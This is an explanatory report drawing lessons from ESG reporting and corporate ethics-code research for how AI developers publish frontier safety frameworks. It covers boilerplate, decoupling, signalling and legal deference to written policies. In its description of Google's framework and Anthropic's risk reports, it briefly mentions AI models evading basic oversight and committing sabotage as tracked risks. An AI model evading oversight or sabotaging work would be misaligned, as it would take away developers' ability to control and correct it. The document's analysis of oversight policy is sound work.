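# Lessons from ESG Reporting and Corporate Ethics Codes for AI Safety Framework Disclosure

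## What sustainability reports, ethics codes and AI safety frameworks are

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from them, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, so there have been only three years to observe how commercial pressure affects these policies.

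Companies have been writing ethics codes and sustainability reports for much longer than AI safety frameworks. An ethics code is a company's written rules of conduct for its staff and officers. A sustainability report, or ESG report, is a company's published account of its environmental, social and governance record. Researchers have spent decades measuring how these codes and reports drift towards standard wording, omission and promises that nobody can check. Their results are probably the best guide to what may happen to AI safety frameworks, though an imperfect one, because the documents differ in content and audience.

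### Ethics codes

Ethics codes go by many names, including code of conduct, business principles and corporate credo. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz define a code as a distinct, formal document that a company develops for itself to guide how at least its managers and employees behave towards one another, the company, outside stakeholders and society. It must contain prescriptions on several issues, so a policy that covers only private use of the office internet does not count. The prescriptions can be as general as a mission statement or as specific as a procedure. A typical code covers conflicts of interest, bribes and gifts, confidential information and the use of company property, and tells employees where to report a breach. Kaptein and Schwartz hold that the board should approve the code because its rules also bind managers.

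Companies officially write ethics codes for employees, but they also have other readers in mind. Scholars have credited codes with improving a company's reputation, reducing its fines after an offence and encouraging the authorities to relax burdensome regulation, so prosecutors may matter to the drafters as much as employees do.

Edgar Heermance published a textbook on ethics codes in 1924. Codes spread in the United States after the foreign-bribery scandals of the 1970s, and again after 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines let courts reduce fines for companies with effective compliance programmes. Enron, the energy trading company whose accounting fraud ended in bankruptcy in December 2001, had a 64-page code. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which, among other things, made listed companies disclose whether they have a code for their senior financial officers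 and, if not, explain why. In a count that Kaptein published in 2004, only 52.5% of the world's 200 largest companies had a code.

### Sustainability reports

A sustainability report covers a company's past year. It typically contains figures on greenhouse gas emissions, energy, water and workplace injuries, a description of how the board oversees these matters, and targets for the years ahead. The company's staff compile it, often with consultants, for investors, customers, employees, regulators and campaign groups.

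For most of their history, sustainability reports were voluntary and companies chose what to include. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit founded in Boston in 1997, tried to standardise them in 2000 by issuing guidelines that listed topics and indicators any company could use. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, *The move to mandatory reporting*, 96% of the world's 250 largest companies by revenue reported on sustainability, and three-quarters of the 250 used the GRI standards. Among the top 100 companies in each of 58 countries and territories, 5,800 in total, 79% reported.

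A newer report from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), found that 97% of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions disclosed sustainability information for 2024. This counts every company with "some form of disclosure", so even a thin chapter in an annual report qualifies.

Legal duties to report on sustainability came late. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive required a first group of companies to report for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2024. Turkey made a set of international standards compulsory from the same year, and several other jurisdictions are following.

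### AI safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more signed later. Signatories also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to explain what role outsiders play in assessing their models and their adherence to these policies.

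METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had therefore not published one.

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists five things a framework should contain: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the whole process. The Forum's members wrote it when only a handful of frameworks existed, and they found that each one committed its developer to act, for example by restricting development or release, if a model crossed a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. METR later compared twelve developers' frameworks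 and found more variation. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. METR found neither kind of halting condition in Cohere's framework.

AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

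As a result, a developer may now keep two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice, including steps that go beyond the law. Much of the new document uses the regulators' terms. For example, its contents page runs from "systemic risk identification" to "allocation of responsibility for risk management".

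### Inside one framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a useful example because it has all the usual parts of an AI safety framework. It is version 3.1 of a policy that Google DeepMind first issued in May 2024.

It covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The fourth combines the automation of AI research with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

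Google sets thresholds in each domain. A *critical capability level* is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path if nobody took precautions. A *tracked capability level*, new in this version, is a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm. For each critical level, Google recommends how strongly the AI industry should protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It grades this protection on a scale from the research institute RAND, to which Google added "2+", meaning level 2 with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

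| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None set |
| CBRN weapons | Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
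| Manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of harm | 2+ |
| Misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None set |
| AI research | Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
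| AI research | Critical (automation) | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google checks the model against its critical levels with "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threat scenarios. For each critical level, it also sets an alert threshold to flag that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves new safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the level and the risk acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. Google reassesses later versions of a model only if they are materially more capable and it believes the gain could undermine its earlier case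 for accepting the risk.

Google's safeguards include security measures, which protect the model's weights, and deployment measures, which limit what users can do with the model. The deployment measures are safety training, monitoring, account bans and the patching of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Google then estimates the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, it also prepares a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the deployment is safe enough. In the misuse domains, Google may judge that releasing its model adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and less well protected.

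The last component is decision rights, the rules on who may approve a release. A deployment that needs approval goes ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google's section on governance structure is three sentences long and names no committee or officer. Some rivals are more specific. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group approve its threat models, and Anthropic (2026) lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body partly outside the company's management, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

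A case from August 2026 illustrates how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest grade in its Preparedness Framework. Under the version then in force, a model at that grade needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

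### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish other safety documents that are easy to confuse with a framework. A system card covers one model and is usually published on the day of the model's release. It describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the model's protections. The framework contains the standing rules, and readers can look in the system card for signs that the developer applied them.

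The format of risk reports is less settled. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a detailed case on misalignment risk once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's deployed models together. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had separate sections on the timing, redaction and external review of these reports.

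The distinction affects which corporate evidence applies. A framework mainly sets rules for future conduct, so it most closely resembles an ethics code. System cards and risk reports describe what a company found and did, much as a sustainability report does. The similarity is only partial because sustainability reports also contain many targets. In KPMG's survey, 95% of the 250 companies published a carbon target.

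### What the documents share, and some terms

In every case the company writes about itself, and outsiders cannot see most of the facts. In October 2024, reviewing the first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Readers of the policy could not have discovered either lapse. Professional readers face the same limit. KPMG's staff collected up to 52 pieces of data on each company, all from public documents. From these they could establish that a report exists and what topics it covers, but not whether it is true.

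Readers also have little time. An investor may hold shares in hundreds of companies. Anyone who follows AI frameworks has fewer companies to track, but the documents change more often. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026.

These conditions allow several kinds of failure. *Boilerplate* is standard wording that could appear in any company's document, such as a pledge to uphold the highest standards of integrity, and so tells a reader little about the company that published it. *Greenwashing* means giving a better impression of environmental performance than the facts support, which a company can do without writing a false sentence. *Decoupling* is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. A company with a precise ban on bribery has decoupled if its sales staff still pay bribes, and a reader cannot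 detect this from the policy's text.

*Materiality*, a term from accounting, is the test of whether a fact or a change matters enough to a reader that the company must report it. The answer depends on the reader. Investors care about what affects profits, while people who live near a factory care about what comes out of it. The EU's directive uses "double materiality", which requires companies to consider both perspectives. About half of the largest companies in KPMG's survey already did.

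*Assurance* is an independent party's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether a report is reliable. With *reasonable assurance*, the higher level, the assurer gives a positive opinion that the report is sound, as in an audit of financial accounts. With *limited assurance*, the assurer checks much less and concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Three-quarters of the companies in IFAC's study obtained assurance on at least part of their sustainability information for 2024, most of it at the limited level.

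## Why publishing a document earns credit whatever it says

Many of the figures in the previous section, such as KPMG's 96% for sustainability reports, show only whether companies have published something. Such figures would still be informative if only companies that took the subject seriously published. Whether that is the case depends on what it takes to produce a document and what a company gains by publishing it.

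### When publishing tells a reader something

Economists call an action a signal if it lets outsiders infer something they cannot observe directly. Suppose there are two kinds of company. A serious company does what its document describes, while a cosmetic company has only the document. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, but they give any company they believe to be serious a reward worth 10, through extra sales, cheaper capital or gentler regulation. A company publishes if the reward exceeds the cost of publishing. Publication therefore separates the two kinds only if it costs a serious company less than 10 and a cosmetic company more than 10.

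Suppose the document costs the serious company 2, because its staff only have to write down what they already do, and costs the cosmetic company 3, because someone has to make the content up. Both still come out well ahead, so the higher cost doesn't deter the cosmetic company. Since both publish, a reader can't tell which kind of company wrote a document from the fact that it exists.

If readers reward only documents with demanding content, such as measured emissions for every plant, the serious company already has the figures, but the cosmetic company would have to build a measurement system. That would raise its cost to 12, so it would do better to stay silent.

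| What readers reward | Serious company | Cosmetic company |
|---|---|---|
| Any document | 10 − 2 = 8, publishes | 10 − 3 = 7, publishes |
| A document with the required content | 10 − 2 = 8, publishes | 10 − 12 = −2, stays silent |

A sceptical reader would stop giving 10 in credit for a document that any company can produce, but cosmetic companies may still publish. If half the companies are serious and all of them publish, a document earns 5 from this reader, which is still more than 3, so every cosmetic company keeps publishing. If only a quarter are serious, a document earns 2.5 when everyone publishes, and cosmetic companies drop out until serious ones make up 30% of publishers and the credit is back at 3. Out of 100 companies, all 25 serious ones and about 58 of the 75 cosmetic ones would publish. Readers could then infer that any company without a document is cosmetic, because every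 serious company has one.

The content requirement can fail too. If a consultant can supply convincing plant-level figures for 6, the cosmetic company gains 4 and publishes again.

Researchers who study sustainability reporting disagree about which of these situations companies are in. Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, describes two rival theories. According to voluntary disclosure theory, companies with good environmental records disclose more because weaker competitors cannot easily copy their strategies. According to legitimacy theory, companies with poor records disclose more because they are under the most pressure to repair their image. If both are partly right, the amount a company publishes is a poor guide to how it behaves.

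### Structures that organisations adopt for legitimacy

The signalling model assumes that readers want to know the truth and cannot easily find it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, were less sure that readers want to know. They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because society expects them to, and that they gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the structures work. In one of their examples, a building's owner needs "No Smoking" signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. In another, a business plan includes an econometric analysis that perhaps no one reads, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

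Structures adopted for outsiders often fit the work badly, since they reflect general expectations rather than the particular work being done. Enforcing them strictly would hinder the organisation's work, and checking compliance would create a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid these problems by decoupling their formal structures from their work. Managers delegate the work to professionals without inspecting it, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Organisations in the same industry therefore end up with similar formal structures but quite different practices.

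Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials and ambiguous goals at face value, because dealing with an organisation through inspection is less stable and less certain than trusting it. They did not regard this as fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work hard in the background to get good results. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement leaves society worse off overall.

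Their paper is a work of theory, illustrated largely with schools and hospitals, and it ends with hypotheses for others to test. For example, they suggested testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections. They expected the pattern where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, which makes the paper useful here. A customer can inspect a car, and a government can legally discredit a bad one, but neither can do this as easily with a high school graduate. They also listed research and development units. A policy for preventing rare catastrophes probably belongs on that list too, since a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the policy works.

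If Meyer and Rowan are right, demanding better content may not be enough. In the worked example, the cosmetic company stays silent because someone looks for the plant-level figures. Readers who prefer not to look pay 10 either way.

### Credit in court

Krawiec showed in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that US law has given companies considerable credit for having compliance programmes. Courts ought to be harder to impress with a document, because a judge can demand evidence and the opposing lawyer has every reason to attack the company's policy.

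After a fraud scandal among defence contractors in the mid-1980s, 55 of them agreed to adopt ethics codes, train their staff and set up hotlines, and largely fended off federal regulators. The 1991 sentencing guidelines closely resembled their agreement. Early drafts of the guidelines had offered no reduction in penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for one.

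Under the guidelines, a judge multiplied a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the organisation was. An "effective" programme could cut the fine by up to 60%. To qualify, a company needed, among other things, a written code, training, monitoring, a way for staff to report violations and a senior person in charge. Krawiec objected that companies can easily mimic these features, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether a programme works, particularly after the event. In the terms of the worked example, the reward was large and the cost of imitation was low.

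The sentencing record does not fit this argument neatly, since only two organisations received the reduction between 1994 and 2001. Krawiec explains that most organisations sentenced under the guidelines were small companies that often could not afford a programme, or were ineligible because senior managers had taken part in the offence. Large companies usually negotiated a settlement or plea agreement, and she reports that their programmes were important in those talks. This is plausible, but a bargaining advantage is much harder to measure than a reduced fine. The expectation of credit seems to have been enough to change what companies did. In a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had "a lot of influence" on their organisation's commitment to ethics.

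Employment law offers clearer cases. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee without the employer's knowledge. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The Court did not say that a written policy was enough, but some lower courts came close to treating it that way. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the defence for an employer that had a policy, a complaint procedure the plaintiff had not used, and a two-hour training session. In a 2000 case, another appeals court held that an employer with no policy specifically on sexual harassment could never show reasonable care, so saying nothing counted against the employer as heavily as the signalling model predicts. Other courts examined policies more closely and rejected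 them as inadequate. Krawiec's cases therefore establish that some judges gave credit for a document, but not how often.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, measured judges' deference to employers' policies. They sampled 1,024 opinions in federal employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, taking roughly every fiftieth case in a legal database. Trained law students recorded how the judges had treated 45 kinds of policy and procedure. The researchers counted a judge as "deferring" to a policy if the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the policy was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. In one New York case they describe, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged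 this but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues then used a logistic regression to relate this treatment to whether the plaintiff won at least something, which happened in 43% of cases. The regression controlled for factors such as the type of claim, the plaintiff's sex and race, and the year.

| How the judge treated a policy | Average number per opinion | Change in log-odds of a plaintiff victory, per policy |
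|---|---|---|
| Accepted it unexamined | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | −1.19 |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | +4.23 |

A coefficient of −1.10 means that the plaintiff's odds of winning fall by about two-thirds. A plaintiff who would otherwise have had a 43% chance would have about a 20% chance, compared with 19% if the judge had examined the policy and approved it. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one that had passed inspection. Judges who examined a policy found it inadequate nearly half the time, though they may have looked hardest at the policies that seemed doubtful.

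Judges deferred to employers' policies more often over time. In the opinions studied, district court judges deferred to at least one policy in 20% to 30% of cases in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeals court judges never did so before 1980, but did in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues used the same set of opinions to argue that such policies first became symbols of compliance inside organisations, and that judges then adopted the employers' view.

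The main weakness of this evidence is that written opinions give judges' stated reasons, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might mention the policy only to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but they offer two reasons to doubt that it fully explains the pattern. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs. It also held, at −1.18, among employers' requests for judgment without a trial in cases of alleged intentional discrimination, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. Neither point settles the direction of cause, but an employer's lawyer who read these opinions would still advise the client to have a policy.

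### Grades for the number of indicators

Before GRI revised its guidelines in 2013, a company could give its sustainability report an "application level" of A, B or C, based on how many of GRI's indicators it disclosed. A plus sign meant that a third party had verified the report. Companies could declare the level themselves, as the Indian conglomerate ITC did in its *Sustainability Report 2010* (2010), which reprints GRI's criteria beside an A+. An A required a response on every core indicator, but the response could be an explanation of why the company had left the indicator out, so a report could earn an A without including every figure.

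GRI meant the levels to describe how transparent a company was. In June 2012 it proposed dropping them because, according to IAS Plus' *GRI opens second comment period on its next generation sustainability reporting guidelines* (2012), some users wrongly took them as an opinion on the quality of the report, or even as a reflection of the company's sustainability performance. Reuters Events reported that some companies liked the levels because they looked like a quality mark.

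The scale also changed what companies wrote. BSR, a sustainability consultancy and business network, reported that most companies using the guidelines thought the levels had turned reporting into a box-ticking exercise. They thought some companies disclosed indicators that were not material to their business just to reach a higher grade. Nor did a high grade guarantee candour. Boiral found that 23 reports graded A or A+ omitted 90% of the significant negative events he had collected from the news.

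This evidence shows how people understood the grades, but it doesn't measure what an A was worth in sales or share price. The readers who confused coverage with quality may also have been the less expert ones. Diouf and Boiral (2017), in *The quality of sustainability reports and impression management*, interviewed 33 people who worked in or around socially responsible investment in Canada, including fund managers, analysts and consultants. They were sceptical of reports that followed GRI's guidelines, and tended to think that companies used these reports to highlight good performance and obscure bad. So some investors do read the content and discount it, though the interviews don't show whether their funds then treated the companies any differently.

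Companies have kept publishing despite readers' doubts. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) cites figures from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, a US standard-setter. Of the companies registered with the US securities regulator, 83% disclosed some sustainability information in their regulatory filings, and about 50% provided fairly generic or boilerplate text. These figures suggest that about three in five of the disclosing companies used wording that could have come from another company. A survey that recorded only whether a company disclosed would have counted all the disclosing companies as successes.

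### Counting AI safety frameworks

Likewise, the easiest question to ask about an AI developer is whether it has published a framework, and METR's total of twelve counts only the developers that have. METR found no halting conditions in Cohere's framework, but anyone who quotes the total alone gives Cohere the same credit as the eight developers that say when they would halt development.

Writing a framework costs little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Readers can therefore learn very little from a framework's existence about how seriously the developer takes the risks. They could learn more from a promise to stop at a stated threshold, because it places the greatest burden on a developer that does not want to stop. But the promise is a burden only if outsiders can find out when a model has reached the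 threshold.

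## How ethics codes came to read alike, and whether they changed conduct

METR's count of AI safety frameworks records whether each developer has published one. Similarly, companies listed in the United States have had to state in their annual reports since 2003 whether they have an ethics code. Researchers have compared the published codes and tried to find out whether they changed anyone's behavior.

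### A duty to have a code or explain

The question comes from Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The section, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7264*, does not order any company to adopt a code. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to write rules on disclosure. Under the rules that the SEC issued in January 2003, a company goes through these steps:

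1. It checks whether it has written standards for its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accountant. Congress had named only the finance staff. The SEC added the chief executive because it thought a company would hold the boss to at least the same standards.
2. It compares those standards with the SEC's definition of a code. They must be reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote five things: honest conduct, including the handling of conflicts of interest; full, fair and understandable disclosure in the company's reports; obedience to the law; prompt internal reporting of breaches; and accountability for following the code.
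3. In its annual report, it states that it has such a code or explains why it doesn't.
4. If it has one, it files the code with the annual report, posts it on its website, or promises a free copy to anyone who asks.

According to eCFR's *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics*, the same five elements were still in force in August 2026.

Some people who commented on the SEC's draft wanted it to require codes to cover particular subjects, such as officers' personal dealings in new share offerings. The SEC declined, replying that codes "do, and should, vary from company to company". It prescribed no wording and left compliance procedures and punishments to each company.

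In November 2003 the SEC approved New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules that required listed companies to adopt a code for all directors, officers and employees, so these companies could no longer choose to have none. The New York exchange listed seven topics that every company should address, including confidentiality, fair dealing and the proper use of company assets. Nasdaq's rule, reprinted in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023), requires the code to meet the Section 406 definition and include an enforcement mechanism.

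### How the texts converged

These rules made it easiest for companies to copy each other, though none required it. For a company lawyer drafting a code in 2003, the surest way to meet the SEC's definition was to repeat its five phrases. The New York exchange's seven topics made convenient headings. The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche had published guidelines for writing a code in 2002. Because companies now had to make their codes available, the lawyer could also read other companies' codes.

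The lawyer also had little reason to add anything, because the rules did not reward unusually specific promises, and an employee or shareholder might later quote one against the company. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found in *Placebo Ethics* that some companies weakened their codes until the codes no longer banned the conflicts of interest that would have required a public waiver.

In *The Cut and Paste Society* (2012), Holder-Webb and Cohen examined the codes of 75 large and small US companies in five industries, as they stood in 2004. They compared what the codes covered and used MyDropbox, a plagiarism-detection service, to find wording that also appeared elsewhere. Both content and language had converged across companies, although the SEC had said it wanted the opposite. Much of the language also made the codes less binding on the companies. Of the extracts Holder-Webb and Cohen had chosen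 to illustrate the shared content, only one, a passage about Enron, turned out to be original.

An anonymous employee said that when codes became compulsory, her company's chief executive said to "go and find out what others are doing" and produce something that looked similar. Sociologists call this mimetic isomorphism, which means that organisations come to resemble one another because they imitate when they are unsure what to do. They call resemblance that comes from an authority's demands coercive isomorphism. Section 406 and the exchange rules created both pressures, since they required a document and left companies unsure what a good one looked like.

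Holder-Webb and Cohen give strong evidence that the codes were similar, but weaker evidence of why. They examined a single year, after the rules had taken effect, so they could not compare the codes with earlier ones. An OECD survey published in 2001 had already found codes at 94 of the 100 largest multinationals, and those may have resembled one another too. Lawyers also routinely reuse standard wording. Holder-Webb and Cohen accepted that this might explain much of the copying, but they did not think it changed their conclusion, because a company that wanted to shape its staff's behaviour would hardly have used someone else's text.

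Codes have since changed, mostly in the same direction. Mendoza College of Business describes a study in which Otteson, Loughran and McDonald compared the codes of 350 large US companies in 2008 and 2019. The average code grew by 29%, or about 1,760 words, and terms such as "bribery", "slavery" and "human rights" became much more common. In earlier work, Loughran and McDonald had found that the 2008 codes shared many whole sentences and that a few codes were essentially identical. *Changes in the contents of corporate codes of ethics* found that the codes of large companies in Canada, where Section 406 is not domestic law, became more prescriptive between 1992 and 2012 and paid more attention to social responsibility. So pressures other than a disclosure rule can also move many codes in one direction. Companies may have learned from the same scandals or responded to the same campaigners.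 Otteson and colleagues left open whether the companies they studied had changed their convictions or only their wording.

### Where detail survived

Holder-Webb and Cohen found one exception in the sections on financial reporting, which still contained legal boilerplate but also gave staff concrete guidance and insisted emphatically on honest accounts. They inferred that companies had understood the scandals as a problem of fraudulent reporting, and so put effort into that subject and little into the rest.

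There are other possible reasons, which matter to anyone who wants AI developers to publish detailed text. Financial reporting already had a large body of outside rules, which gave drafters specific material to use. Auditors also examine a listed company's accounts every year, whereas hardly anyone outside a company checks whether its managers have dealt "fairly" with suppliers. The same Act sharply raised the maximum prison terms for fraud. An accountant who misread a vague instruction could do the company serious harm, so the company had its own reason to be clear.

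These reasons all applied to financial reporting at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. Together, they suggest that a text stays detailed where a company expects someone competent to compare it with what happened, and where its own staff need it to do their jobs. A general demand for better codes does not create either condition.

The exception also shows that shared wording isn't always empty. Two companies can use the same sentence about recording revenue because both follow the same accounting standard, and that sentence may still give an employee exact instructions.

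### Why studies of codes disagree

A code could improve behaviour even if it was copied, and careful writing did not guarantee that it would. In 2008, Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of whether codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

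The tally is less informative than it looks because the studies tested different things. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that some researchers defined a code as a set of detailed rules and others as a statement of values. Some studies tested whether codes reduced fraud, and others whether they improved the company's reputation. In one survey, 68 of 100 Canadian companies that replied thought their code was good for profits, but that opinion is weak evidence of how their employees behave. Kaptein and Schwartz also list one 1987 study by Mathews under three headings, as weak, null and mixed.

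Methods differed just as much, and 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions. In one of the larger ones, Adams and colleagues asked 766 American workers how ethically people behaved where they worked, then compared the answers of those whose employers had a code with the answers of the rest. Hegarty and Sims instead ran an experiment in which 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a marketing simulation. Students behaved more ethically when a letter from the "company president" supported ethical conduct than when it did not mention the subject. Kaptein and Schwartz count this as evidence that codes work, although the letter would not meet their own definition of a code.

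### What the combined results show

A meta-analysis improves on a tally because it combines the sizes of different studies' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) combined 63 results from 36 studies, all published before 2004.

To compare people or companies that had a code with those that didn't, she used *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If *d* is 0.2 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the group with a code scores higher than about 58% of the group without one, compared with 50% if codes made no difference. Where studies measured enforcement or management support on a scale, she used the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. The two measures are not comparable, so an *r* of 0.144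 is not a smaller effect than a *d* of 0.172.

| Comparison | Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or no code | Individuals' behaviour | *d* = 0.202 | 0.090 to 0.314 | 8 |
| Code or no code | Company behaviour | *d* = 0.172 | 0.037 to 0.307 | 10 |
| Enforcement or none | Individuals' intentions | *d* = 0.378 | −0.003 to 0.758 | 3 |
| More or less enforcement | Company behaviour | *r* = 0.144 | 0.006 to 0.281 | 2 |
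| Management support or none | Individuals' intentions | *d* = 0.010 | −0.175 to 0.194 | 2 |
| More or less management support | Company behaviour | *r* = 0.226 | 0.165 to 0.288 | 5 |

Having a code is associated with slightly better behaviour. The evidence on enforcement is weak. Its effect on individuals' intentions narrowly misses statistical significance, and its effect on company behaviour is estimated from two surveys. Schell-Busey calculates that one unpublished study finding no effect would reduce the estimate for company behaviour to 0.100. Support from top managers has the most reliable link with company behaviour, but it accounts for only about 5% of the differences in that behaviour (*r* = 0.226). In one researcher's experiments, which randomly varied management support in written scenarios, that support made almost no difference to what people said they would do.

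Schell-Busey could not test the effect of training or compare detailed codes with vague ones, because the original studies rarely described how companies had introduced their codes. Her meta-analysis offers only weak evidence that enforcement makes codes work, and none that training does. Many people who write about codes assume that a code works if the company trains its staff and enforces the rules, and they may well be right.

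The underlying data are a bigger worry than the small numbers. About 86% of the studies relied on people's reports of their own or their company's conduct, and only about 5% used official records. Someone who likes their employer may rate both its ethics programme and its conduct highly, which would produce a positive correlation even if the programme did nothing. Random assignment removes that problem, and in the studies that used it, codes had a larger effect on people's ethical judgments (0.491, against 0.083 in the rest), which counts in their favour. But participants have nothing at stake when they judge a scenario, and in the three laboratory experiments that observed behaviour, the average effect was 0.112 and not statistically significant.

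### Section 406 codes and corrected accounts

Ahluwalia, O.C. Ferrell, Linda Ferrell and Rittenberg studied 176 Fortune 500 companies using a more objective outcome, earnings restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. According to Belmont University's *Belmont Business Ethics Professors Validate Effectiveness of Sarbanes-Oxley 406*, 67 of the companies had a specific code for senior financial officers in 2005, and only 77 had one at a later count. Companies with such a code caught misreporting earlier, and their restatements tapered off significantly.

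Linda Ferrell concluded that the results "clearly confirm" that adopting a specific code improves financial reporting. The study's design can't support a claim that strong, because the companies chose whether to write a specific code. A company with a careful finance department might be more likely both to write its own code and to get its accounts right. Fewer restatements can also mean either that a company makes fewer mistakes or that it admits fewer.

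*Does Being Ethical Pay for Firms?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how Ahluwalia, the Ferrells and Gandhi sorted the 176 companies for a later study. One group had written a customised code for their financial officers after the Act. The other included companies with no such code and companies that used an existing generic one. This is closer to a comparison between companies that wrote their own text and companies that did not, which makes it more relevant to boilerplate than the post suggests. It does not measure what the law achieved, because a generic code that covered the SEC's five elements satisfied Section 406 in full.

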